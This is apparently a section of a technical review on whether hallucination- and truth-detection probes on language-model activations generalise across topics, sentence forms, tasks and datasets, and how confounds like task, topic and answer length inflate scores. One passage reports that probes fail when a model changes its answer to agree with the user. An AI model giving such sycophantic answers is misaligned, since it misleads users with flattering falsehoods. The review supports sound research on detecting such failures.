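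A probe can score well on a random split by learning a shortcut that works only within one topic. In Azaria and Mitchell's statements about chemical elements, a false atomic number belongs to another element, so for a light element such as hydrogen the false number is usually far too large. A probe could learn to flag large numbers next to the names of light elements, which would help with new statements about elements but not with statements about cities. A random split is still the right test for a detector that will be used only on topics in its training data.

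A topic-held-out test removes this kind of shortcut, because no training examples come from the test topic. A probe that passes has learned something that applies across topics. That could be truth, but it could also be another feature the topics share, such as a sentence template. Other tests change other features as well as the topic.

| Left out of training | Example | What a pass shows | What a failure can mean |
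|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Train on trivia questions, test on medical ones from another source | The signal survives a new topic, question style and labelling rule together | Any of the three could be the cause |
| A task | Train on single statements, test on summaries | The signal is not tied to one use of the model | The new task may need a different check, such as comparison with a source text |
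| A sentence form | Train on plain statements, test on negated ones | The probe responds to the claim and not just the words in it | The probe relies on wording, or the model represents the new form differently |
| A way of producing answers | Train on supplied answers, test on generated ones | The probe works on the kind of output it will see in use | The probe learned how the supplied answers were worded, or its threshold no longer fits |

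Papers often call all of these "out-of-distribution" tests, so the term alone doesn't tell a reader what changed.

A probe may fail on a new topic for two reasons. It may have learned something that doesn't carry over, or the model's activations may not separate true from false statements on that topic, perhaps because the model learned little about it. Training another probe on the new topic helps tell these apart. If the new probe works, the activations contain the needed information and the original probe failed to use it.

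### Leaving out one topic at a time

Azaria and Mitchell built their dataset in 2023 to test detectors on topics left out of training, because they couldn't find an existing dataset that covered several separate topics. It has 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six topics.

1. Feed every statement to the language model and save the activations from layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32.
2. Set one topic aside. Without the 1,458 statements about cities, for example, 4,626 statements on five topics remain.
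3. Train a classifier on those five topics, using the activations from one layer.
4. Test it on the topic set aside.
5. Train and test twice more from different random starting weights, and average the three accuracies.
6. Return the topic to the pool and set aside the next one, until every topic has been the test topic.

Six topics, five layers and three runs require 90 classifiers for each language model. The table gives the results for each model's best layer.

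| Held-out topic | Statements | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81% | 92% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81% | 87% |
| Inventions | 876 | 73% | 89% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68% | 83% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 61% | 78% |
| Average | | 71% | 83% |

Both models are several generations old, so these accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. The spread between topics still matters when interpreting such a test, because an average of 71% would poorly predict accuracy on a seventh topic when the six results range from 61% to 81%.

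Azaria and Mitchell suspect the differences come from the language models' own training data, which probably contained more about cities and companies than about chemical elements and most animals. They deliberately trained no probes on the test topic, so their results can't show whether the animal statements were hard for the probe or for the model.

The OPT classifiers were right on 86% of their training examples, 15 points above their average on held-out topics. That gap overstates how much accuracy drops because the topic is new, since classifiers fit their training examples better than new ones even when the topic is the same. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random, leaving nothing real to learn, the classifier still got 62.5% of its training examples right. Measuring the effect of the new topic alone would require comparing against a random split.

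Two baselines suggest that the probes didn't rely on wording alone. A classifier of the same design got only 54% on held-out topics when it used activations from BERT. OPT also got 54% when asked directly, even though its prompt included labelled examples from the test topic.

A topic is only held out if its facts don't appear elsewhere in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the procedure with LLaMA 30b and added a seventh set of 10,000 statements about capital cities. Their probes were 97% accurate on capitals, but this set overlaps heavily with the cities set, which remained in the training data.

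### Choosing the layer and threshold without the test topic

If researchers try five layers and report the one that scores best on the held-out topic, that score will tend to be too high because they used the topic to choose the layer. They can avoid this by choosing the layer with the same leave-one-out procedure, repeated inside the training data.

With cities held out, five topics remain. Each layer gets five classifiers, each trained on four of these topics and tested on the fifth, so that every topic is the test topic once. The layer with the best average accuracy is then used for a new classifier, which is trained on all five topics and tested once on cities. With five layers to compare, this takes 26 classifiers per held-out topic, or 156 for all six, not counting repeats with different starting weights.

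Azaria and Mitchell instead compared layers by their accuracy on the held-out topics. This probably did little harm in their case. Whichever topic is set aside, layer 20 of OPT has the highest average accuracy on the other five, and so does layer 16 of Llama 2. (The check is imperfect, because the classifiers for those other five topics had trained on the one set aside.)

Choosing between training runs can cause the same problem. Levinstein and Herrmann trained ten probes for each topic and layer and kept the most accurate. If they judged accuracy on the held-out topic, the reported accuracy is too high. If ten probes were equally good and their measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 3 points above the average.

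The same inner loop can set the threshold. It scores each training topic with a probe that wasn't trained on that topic, and those scores are a better guide to a new topic than the scores a probe gives its own training examples. The threshold can still be wrong if the new topic shifts all the scores up or down. AUROC won't show this error because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

This happened with OPT's own statements, where layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.76. If the scores of true and false statements followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 69%. That is close to the 71% Azaria and Mitchell got after raising the threshold from its default, which gave 64%.

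The choice of layer didn't carry over either. Layer 20 was best on the six topics, but on generated statements its AUROC was only 0.72 and its accuracy was 66% even with a new threshold. For someone who had fixed the layer in advance, 66% is a fairer estimate of accuracy than 71%.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes that pass the test on held-out topics also work on negated statements. They negated statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. They first trained probes only on the original statements, leaving out the topic being tested. Then they trained new probes on all the original statements, including that topic, plus negated statements from the other topic.

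| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, original | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Facts, negated | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Facts, negated, after training on negated companies | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies, original | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Companies, negated | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies, negated, after training on negated facts | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Five of the six probes trained without negation did worse than guessing on negated facts. At layer 56, a probe that ignored the word "not" would be right on about 18% of negated facts, because it would get each one wrong whenever it got the original right. A probe that handled negation perfectly would be right on 82%. The actual probe was right on 37%, so it seems to have responded partly to whether the things mentioned belong together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "not".

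Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements, rather than truth itself. Adding negated examples to the training data helped less than one might expect. But the expanded data also included the original of each test statement, with the opposite label, which could mislead a probe that had learned individual facts.

Bao and colleagues argue that the language model is at fault, not the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about one topic and tested them on the negations of the same statements, for six topics and eight Llama models. A probe passed a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5.

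| Models | Topics passed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 |

The pattern is clear, and from Llama 2 13B Chat onwards the type of probe hardly mattered. But the pass mark is so low that a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass and still be nearly useless. The topic also stayed the same, so the experiment tested only a new sentence form. Bao and colleagues chose the layers using labelled statements that included negated ones, which gives the probes a small advantage they wouldn't have in practice.

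Probes can also do well on negated statements if their training data includes some. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a linear classifier trained on plain and negated statements about one topic works on other topics, both for those two forms and for types of statement not used in training. A classifier trained only on plain statements fails on negated ones.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested neural-network probes on negated versions of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The probes performed as well as on the original statements. The researchers conclude that the problem lies in the trained probe, not in the model's representation.

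These results are compatible. A model's activations may separate true from false negated statements well, but in a different way from plain ones, so a probe trained only on plain statements fails on negated ones. In more capable models, the two ways may be more alike. Haller and colleagues didn't test the older LLaMA 30b, so it may still have had a real weakness. The training data should include negated sentences, because nobody can tell in advance which explanation applies to a given model.

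### Statements that look unfamiliar

Haller and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the signal itself survives when text looks less like what the model saw in its own training. They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the result looked by its perplexity:

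$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. If the model assigned every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Text has a higher perplexity when the model assigns its tokens lower probabilities. On OLMo, a model with public training data, perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's phrases appeared in that data.

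They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models and four datasets. They trained and tested each probe on text altered in the same way, so the experiment did not test transfer. A low score means the activations no longer separate true from false statements well, even for a probe trained on text with the same alterations.

On the original statements in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and Yoda-style word order raised the statements' perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC more than these changes did, though it hardly changed the perplexity. The decline was steepest on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and it was about as steep on the questions the model could answer correctly as on the full set.

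Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, declined fastest, and Gemma 3 4B declined slowest. More capable models have been found to handle negation better, so a model can handle one kind of change well and still be fragile under another. Results also varied by topic. AUROC held up well on sociology and marketing, but on high-school world history it started high and fell sharply.

A probe tested on a new topic may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as typos in users' questions or a different language. Typos and French are more common in real use than the stray punctuation Haller and colleagues added, which they acknowledge is rare.

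### From simple statements to other tasks

Several studies found that probes generalize well to new data. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements from six topics and tested them on questions with Llama 3.1 8B. One test used 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with one right and one wrong answer per question. Another used the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions. The probes generally worked on both, and better when the prompt contained example questions and answers. Including some wrong examples made little difference.

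The probes also generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself, perhaps because simple statements give a cleaner contrast between true and false. A probe trained on the new topic is therefore not always the best benchmark for a transferred one.

On TriviaQA, 55.3% of the generated answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. If a rejected answer counts as flagged, these figures imply that the probe caught 35% of the wrong answers and flagged 7% of the correct ones. This filtering is useful when 45% of answers are wrong. If only 5% were wrong, the same rates would give a precision of 21%, meaning that only 21% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

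In the broadest comparison, the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), mishajw trained eight types of probe on each of 18 datasets at ten layers of Llama 2 13B Chat, and tested each probe on every dataset. There were about 1,440 probes. The datasets included product reviews, news categories, school science questions, number comparisons and statements about cities. The topic, task and prompt format often changed together from one dataset to another.

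The post measures transfer as recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. If a probe trained on news articles gets 72% on number comparisons and the best probe trained on number comparisons gets 90%, the recovered accuracy is 80%. From layer 13 upwards, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best one, a mean-difference probe trained on a set of Wikipedia categories, averaged 92.8%.

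Recovered accuracy can make weak probes look good. On a two-answer dataset, guessing recovers 56% of the best direct probe's accuracy if that probe gets 90%, but 81% if it gets only 62%. A reader objected that even a random probe would recover 100%. mishajw replied that the benchmark was the best probe for each dataset and that its accuracies looked sensible, though the post doesn't list them.

The 92.8% also comes from choosing the best probe using validation questions from the same 18 datasets, so the probe would probably do a little worse on a new dataset. Most of the tests compared scores between the possible answers to one question, which doesn't require a threshold. Someone with a single answer to check would need one, because they have no other answers to compare it with.

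The post also found that the noise-corrected mean-difference probe did better than the plain one on the dataset it was trained on but worse on others, which supports Marks and Tegmark's choice to use the plain version for new datasets. In a comment, a coauthor of their paper reported that transfer improved with model size across Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes across different kinds of truth. The probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed almost entirely when a model changed its answer to agree with the user. In such cases the model may well have the right answer available, so this failure is more relevant to detecting lies than hallucinations.

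### From one question set to another

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to improve transfer by training probes to predict whether the model would give different answers if asked again, instead of training them on labels of right and wrong answers.

To create the training labels, they have the model answer each question ten times and group the answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong in one group. If a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of the answers falls in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

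$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings have an entropy of 2.3. If six answers share one meaning, three share another and one has a third, the entropy is 0.90. A threshold then divides the questions into high and low entropy, and a logistic regression probe learns to predict a question's class from the activations of a single answer. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question instead of ten.

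Kossen and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions (TriviaQA, SQuAD, the biomedical BioASQ and Natural Questions). All four sets require the models to generate factual answers, so the held-out test changed the subject and style of the questions but not the basic task. On new question sets, their probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness labels, but methods that sample ten answers at test time still did better than their probes.

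They suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in activations than truth is, because uncertainty is a property of the model and doesn't depend on outside facts. But the probes share a weakness with semantic entropy, the method they imitate. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, which is the problem Darshan and colleagues found with repeated errors.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses every layer, because the layer that works best on the training data may not work best on new data. The detector compresses the activation of the answer's last token at each layer to 128 numbers, then passes the sequence through a small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each layer.

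They used five question sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, and three sets made from Wikidata about the countries of cities, the birth dates of players and the casts of films. Training on each set and testing on each of the others gives 20 combinations. They compared their detector with four ways of using ordinary single-layer probes that need no data from the new set:

- use the last layer
- use the layer that was most accurate on validation data from the training set
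- for each answer, use the layer whose probe is most confident
- take a majority vote of all the layers

Averaged over the 20 combinations, the detector had a higher AUROC than the last layer and the majority vote on all five models, by 1% to 6%. It beat the most accurate layer on four models and the most confident layer on three. Choosing a layer on the training data therefore did nearly as well as using the much larger detector.

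A percentage gain doesn't show whether the detector is any good, since a 5% gain on an AUROC of 0.55 adds less than 0.03. With Llama 7B, the detector trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.82 on other TriviaQA questions but 0.57 on questions about cities. The one trained on Natural Questions fell from 0.87 on its own dataset to 0.56 on cities. With Gemma 2B, the detector trained on TriviaQA had 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.79 on cities, so the same change of topic can lower AUROC for one model's detector but not for another's.

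Suresh and colleagues also found that their detector beat semantic entropy probes by 15% to 45%. It beat ordinary last-layer probes, which learned from correctness labels, by at most 6%, so the ordinary probes must also have beaten the semantic entropy probes on average. This conflicts with Kossen and colleagues' result. The two studies share only two question sets, and models may repeat the same wrong answer on the Wikidata questions. Neither study shows which kind of label generally transfers better.

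### From one kind of long answer to another

Han and colleagues tested transfer on longer answers, which are closer to how people use chatbots. They trained on answers covering at least 25 topics from LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed facts about particular things, and tested on biographies of 30 people. The labelling rule also changed, because the LongFact checker uses web search and the biography checker uses Wikipedia.

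The probes' AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76 on the Llama models' own text come from these biographies. The probes did better than several methods that sample answers repeatedly and use more than ten times as much computation. There is no score on held-out LongFact topics, so the results show that the probes work on biographies but not how much worse they do there than on LongFact. To train the probes, Han and colleagues pooled claims from all topics and split them at random into three parts for cross-validation. Claims about the same subject could therefore appear in both the training and validation data, but not in both the training data and the final test on biographies.

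The researchers tested probes on text from other Llama models as well as on GPT-4o-mini's answers. The probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.73 on its own model's biographies, 0.71 on the 70-billion model's and 0.70 on the 405-billion model's. But the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better on the largest model's text (0.77) than on its own model's (0.74). Testing a probe on another model's text can therefore make hallucinations easier or harder to detect.

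## When topic or format predicts the label

A probe that fails on a new topic may have learned to detect something other than falsehood. Suppose a model gets most chemistry questions wrong and most geography questions right. A probe could then score well on a mix of the two just by recognising chemistry. Topic is a confound in this case, meaning a feature that predicts the label without being the hallucination itself. Prompt format and the wording or length of the answer can also be confounds.

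### A good score from the topic alone

Suppose a test set has 100 outputs about chemistry, of which 80 are hallucinations, and 100 about geography, of which 20 are. A detector that scores every chemistry output 1 and every geography output 0 has an AUROC of 0.5 within each topic, because all the scores tie. Its pooled AUROC, which compares every hallucination with every correct output regardless of topic, is 0.8.

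| Hallucination from | Correct output from | Pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Geography | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Geography | Chemistry | 400 | 0 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 1,600 | 800 (ties count half) |
| Geography | Geography | 1,600 | 800 (ties count half) |
| Total | | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.80, although the detector can't tell a true statement about chemistry from a false one. There is a quicker way to get this figure. For any detector that only answers yes or no, with recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

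$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + R - F}{2}$$

Flagging all the chemistry outputs catches 80% of the hallucinations and flags 20% of the correct outputs, which gives 0.80 again.

Only 32% of the pairs come from the same topic, so the pooled AUROC is a weak measure of performance within a topic. If the detector also ranked 70% of the same-topic pairs correctly, the pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.86.

Knowing that a model is bad at chemistry is still useful, for example for deciding which questions need a human expert. But it doesn't help identify which chemistry answers are wrong, and it could be misleading when applied to a model with different weak topics.

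### Task type in RAGTruth

RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news articles, and writing an overview of a business from data in JSON, a structured text format. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) counted how often each model hallucinated on each task.

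| Model | Overviews | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86% | 52% | 46% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 40% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 38% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 4% | 8% |

They suspected that these differences explained the good results of ReDeEP, then a leading detector on this dataset. ReDeEP combines a measure of how strongly the model's attention draws on the source text with a measure of how much the layers that store the model's own knowledge change the activations. Its premise is that the first is lower and the second higher when the model hallucinates.

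To test their suspicion, they wrote a rule that flags every overview and nothing else, without using the answer itself. On Llama 2 7B's answers, the rule had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP, 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.71 for semantic entropy probes. Across seven models, the rule's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.81.

The 0.71 follows from the paper's precision figures, which imply that the 450 test answers from Llama 2 7B contained 123 hallucinations among 150 overviews, 52 among 150 answers to questions and 51 among 150 summaries. The rule caught 123 of the 226 hallucinations (54%) and flagged 27 of the 224 correct answers (12%), which gives (1 + 0.544 − 0.121)/2 = 0.71.

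ReDeEP scored 0.73 when the tasks were pooled, but only 0.40 on overviews, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries. These figures imply that it correctly ranked about 80% of the pairs from different tasks, almost the same as the rule's 79%. It correctly ranked only 55% of the pairs from the same task, which make up 27% of all pairs.

A probe can also easily identify the task. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's last-layer activations to recognise the JSON task, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0. A hallucination probe could therefore use this information, though the result doesn't show that every probe does.

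Their own logistic regression for hallucinations had a pooled AUROC of 0.80 on Llama 2 7B. It scored 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on overviews and 0.64 on summaries, so the activations contained some signal within each task. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best-performing layer.

### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

They then took detectors they had trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models wrote the answers, and Llama 3 70B judged them against reference answers. On Llama 2 7B, all five detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. A logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.69, so the activations contained a signal that the RAGTruth detectors missed.

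ReDeEP needs no trained classifier, but it has settings that need tuning, and those didn't carry over either. With Llama 3 8B on Dolly, another dataset of answers based on source texts, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

Some of the transfer scores may be too low. For the logistic regression, the published AUROC often equals the published recall to four decimal places. That happens when researchers calculate AUROC from yes-or-no predictions and average recall over the two classes. A probe whose threshold no longer fits would then score about 0.5 even if it still ranked the outputs well. SAPLMA's result doesn't seem to have this problem, because its AUROC was 0.55 even though it flagged every SQuAD answer. That score is weak evidence that SAPLMA also lost most of its ability to rank the answers.

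Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers

- start from a precise definition of hallucination
- compare a detector with naive rules based on features of the dataset
- compare it with simple linear probes
- tune it on one dataset and test it on another
- check that it handles logic such as negation
- test whether it can point to the wrong part of an answer.

They also suggest postponing work on a general detector and starting with narrower problems, such as detecting whether a model has information about a particular person or place.

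The naive rule is the cheapest of these checks, and it was enough to change the reading of ReDeEP's results.

### Stronger results on the same dataset

*Grounding Probes* shows that a probe can do well on RAGTruth without relying mainly on the task. Its probes read the activations of a separate model that processes the source, question and answer. The best one had an AUROC of 0.894 when the tasks were pooled, compared with 0.880 on overviews, 0.858 on questions and 0.838 on summaries, an average of 0.859. Pooling therefore added about 0.035, far less than for ReDeEP.

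Pooling also mixes answers from six models whose hallucination rates range from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B, so a detector could score better by recognising a model's writing style. The probe's AUROC was 0.857 when computed separately for each model and then averaged.

Other detectors' scores in the same comparison depended more on pooling the tasks. MiniCheck, a smaller model that checks an answer's text against its source, scored 0.66 on the whole test set but 0.49 to 0.61 on the separate tasks.

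The difference from the earlier study may come from how the probes read the activations. Dubanowska and colleagues used only the last token, while *Grounding Probes* averages over the whole answer. Using the second-last token instead lowered its cross-validation AUROC by at least 0.10. *Grounding Probes* also trained on 15,090 answers and limited the probe to 512 combinations of the activation values, which reduced overfitting.

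### Score offsets between topics

Pooling topics can also make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose correct answers about mathematics score 1 and false ones score 2, while correct answers about history score 11 and false ones score 12, and the four groups are the same size. AUROC is 1.0 within each topic. But the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because every false mathematics answer scores lower than every correct history answer, and those pairs make up a quarter of all pairs of a false and a correct answer.

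No single threshold works for both topics. A threshold of 1.5 catches every hallucination but also flags every true history answer, so the false positive rate is 50%. If 10% of the answers on each topic were false, precision would be 18%. A threshold of 11.5 causes no false alarms but misses every false mathematics answer.

The damage grows with the number of topics. If *T* equally large topics have the same share of hallucinations and their scores don't overlap, a detector that is perfect within each topic has a pooled AUROC of

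$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2T}$$

With ten topics, that is 0.55, barely above chance.

Offsets can also combine with differences in prevalence. In the chemistry and geography example, suppose a detector is perfect within each topic but scores every geography answer above every chemistry answer. The pooled AUROC would be only 0.36, because most hallucinations are about chemistry.

### Offsets in geometric scores

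Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) found a real case of this in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* They tested three scores that need no labels on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The hidden score measures the volume spanned by the activations of a text's tokens. Matrix entropy measures how evenly those activations spread over different directions. The attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

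They wrote questions with numerical answers in three domains: multiplying whole numbers, giving the year of a historical event, and counting how often a word appears in a list. They supplied the answers in a fixed sentence and made some of them wrong by adding a number to the correct answer. The table shows AUROC for the largest errors.

| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three domains |
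|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The attention score did worse on the combined data than on any single domain. Scores differed much more between domains than between correct and wrong answers, as in the invented example. Part of the drop may also come from having to use one layer for all three domains in the combined test. Yeats and colleagues report the best layer for each test, which was near the end of the network for multiplication but near the middle for history and counting.

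One remedy is to subtract each domain's average score from the scores of its outputs. This needs no labels, but it requires knowing each output's domain and having a batch of outputs from that domain. The average also rises with the share of hallucinations, so the correction would lower scores too much in domains where hallucinations are common.

Yeats and colleagues normalised each answer against altered copies of itself instead of using domain averages. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the answer and ran the model on each of the six copies. They then subtracted the copies' average score from the original score and divided by the copies' standard deviation:

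$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i - \mu)^2}}$$

Here *f* is the original score, *f*<sub>i</sub> is the score of copy *i*, *k* is the number of copies and μ is their average. Suppose an answer scores 3.0 and its copies score 3.4, 3.6, 3.5, 3.3, 3.7 and 3.5. The copies average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the normalised score is about −3.9. A change of domain might add 10 to all seven scores, but the normalised score would stay the same.

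On the smallest errors, normalising raised the combined AUROC from 0.55–0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. Removing the offsets between domains can't explain all of this gain, because subtracting a constant from every score in a domain doesn't change the AUROC within that domain. Before normalisation, the hidden score's AUROC on these errors was 0.88 within multiplication, 0.66 within history and 0.51 within counting.

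The copies probably help because they let the detector compare candidate answers. A correct original should stand out because all the copies are wrong, while a wrong original is usually one wrong answer among several. The method therefore solves an easier problem than judging one answer alone, and it takes seven runs of the model instead of one. It is also unclear how to make suitable copies when the answer is a name or an explanation.

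### Supplied answers and a text-only baseline

Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for confounds in the wording of answers across six datasets. Four (HaluEval, the medical MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal dataset) put a ready-made answer in the prompt. The researchers class the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as generated.

Their control is a text-similarity baseline that doesn't use the model's activations. They treat a detector's score as suspect unless it beats this baseline by at least 0.05. For Llama 3.3 70B, the table compares the baseline with SAPLMA and DRIFT, their own probe, which uses changes in activations from layer to layer. The last column shows DRIFT's score when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and is taken from a separate experiment on transfer between datasets.

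| Dataset | Text only | SAPLMA | DRIFT, main results | DRIFT, transfer experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

On HaluEval, the baseline separates correct answers from hallucinated ones almost perfectly using only the text. DRIFT's score of 0.96 is therefore no evidence that the activations add anything, which is consistent with its drop to 0.62 on generated answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also resampled the test data and shuffled the labels, but neither check can detect this kind of shortcut.

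SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on the same dataset, so a detector doesn't necessarily use an available shortcut. The text baseline shows only what a detector could have learned without activations.

On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA beat the text baseline by 0.14. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also count DRIFT's result on TruthfulQA as a real signal, but its lead there is 0.04, below their own margin. SAPLMA's lead there is 0.06.

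The HaluBench result is also harder to interpret because the dataset combines several sources. According to *Token-Guard* (2026), these include HaluEval, RAGTruth and sets of questions on finance, Covid-19 and biomedical research. If the share of hallucinations differs between sources, a probe could score higher by recognising the source, as ReDeEP seems to have done with the tasks in RAGTruth. Separate scores for each source would show whether this happened, but the published tables give only one score for the whole dataset.

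DRIFT's best transfer between datasets was a score of 0.73 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval. The overlap may also explain this score, since some of the test examples may have come from HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu interpret the result as transfer between datasets of the same type, although they class HaluEval's answers as supplied and HaluBench's as generated.

### Conflicting figures in the PARALLAX results

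Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table gives 0.78 for the method that measures how much activations vary between sampled answers, and 0.39 for another method, PRISM. If 0.78 is correct, a detector that needs no labels worked fairly well on the dataset they describe as the hardest.

DRIFT scores lower in the transfer experiment than in its main results on all six datasets. The gap matters most for HaluEval. If 0.64 is the right score for supplied answers, then the score for generated answers, 0.62, is almost the same, and most of the 0.34 drop disappears. The two experiments may have used different set-ups. DRIFT's MedHallu score also differs between tables, at 0.89 in another table and 0.55 in the main results.

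The text baseline's 0.98 on HaluEval doesn't depend on any of this, since it involves no probe. It is their safest finding and a good reason to distrust high scores on that dataset. The conclusion that activations contain almost no signal on RAGTruth is much less secure, because *Grounding Probes* reached 0.88 to 0.89 there with four models.

One possible reason for that contradiction is that the probes read different text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that no answer text is present to exploit on RAGTruth. If their probes read only the prompt, near-chance scores would be expected. *Grounding Probes* got 0.52 from the last token before the answer.

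### Answer length

Wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of supplied answers to questions about financial filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. A detector could do well on these pairs by counting words. By contrast, 71.1% of the hallucinated answers and 66.9% of the faithful ones contained a digit, so a rule that flags answers with digits would have an AUROC of only 0.52.

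Length also matters when models write their own answers. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues had two models answer questions from three datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. They then used length as a detector, scoring longer answers as more likely to be wrong. The table gives average AUROC over the three datasets. Eigenscore measures how much the activations of several sampled answers differ.

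| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Eigenscore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

On Mistral, the average length of the sampled answers detected hallucinations better than Eigenscore did. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may largely be an indirect measure of length.

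Answer length can also affect the labels. Many studies count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is above 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and ROUGE-L, their harmonic mean, is 0.29. The rule labels this correct answer as a hallucination because it is a full sentence.

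If an overlap rule mislabels answers because of their length, a detector that responds to length gets credit for agreeing with the faulty labels. Janiak and colleagues found that the AUROC of perplexity on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions fell from 0.85 with overlap labels to 0.58 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. They also repeated the sentences in the model's answers, which adds no information. With four repetitions, AUROC under the overlap rule rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

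The geometric scores may be sensitive to length too. Yeats and colleagues also tested answers that stopped too early and answers that repeated themselves with different numbers. On multiplication, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.99 on the unfinished answers and 0.00 on the repetitive ones, while matrix entropy had 0.00 and 0.99. Since the unfinished answers are short and the repetitive ones long, length could explain much of this reversal.

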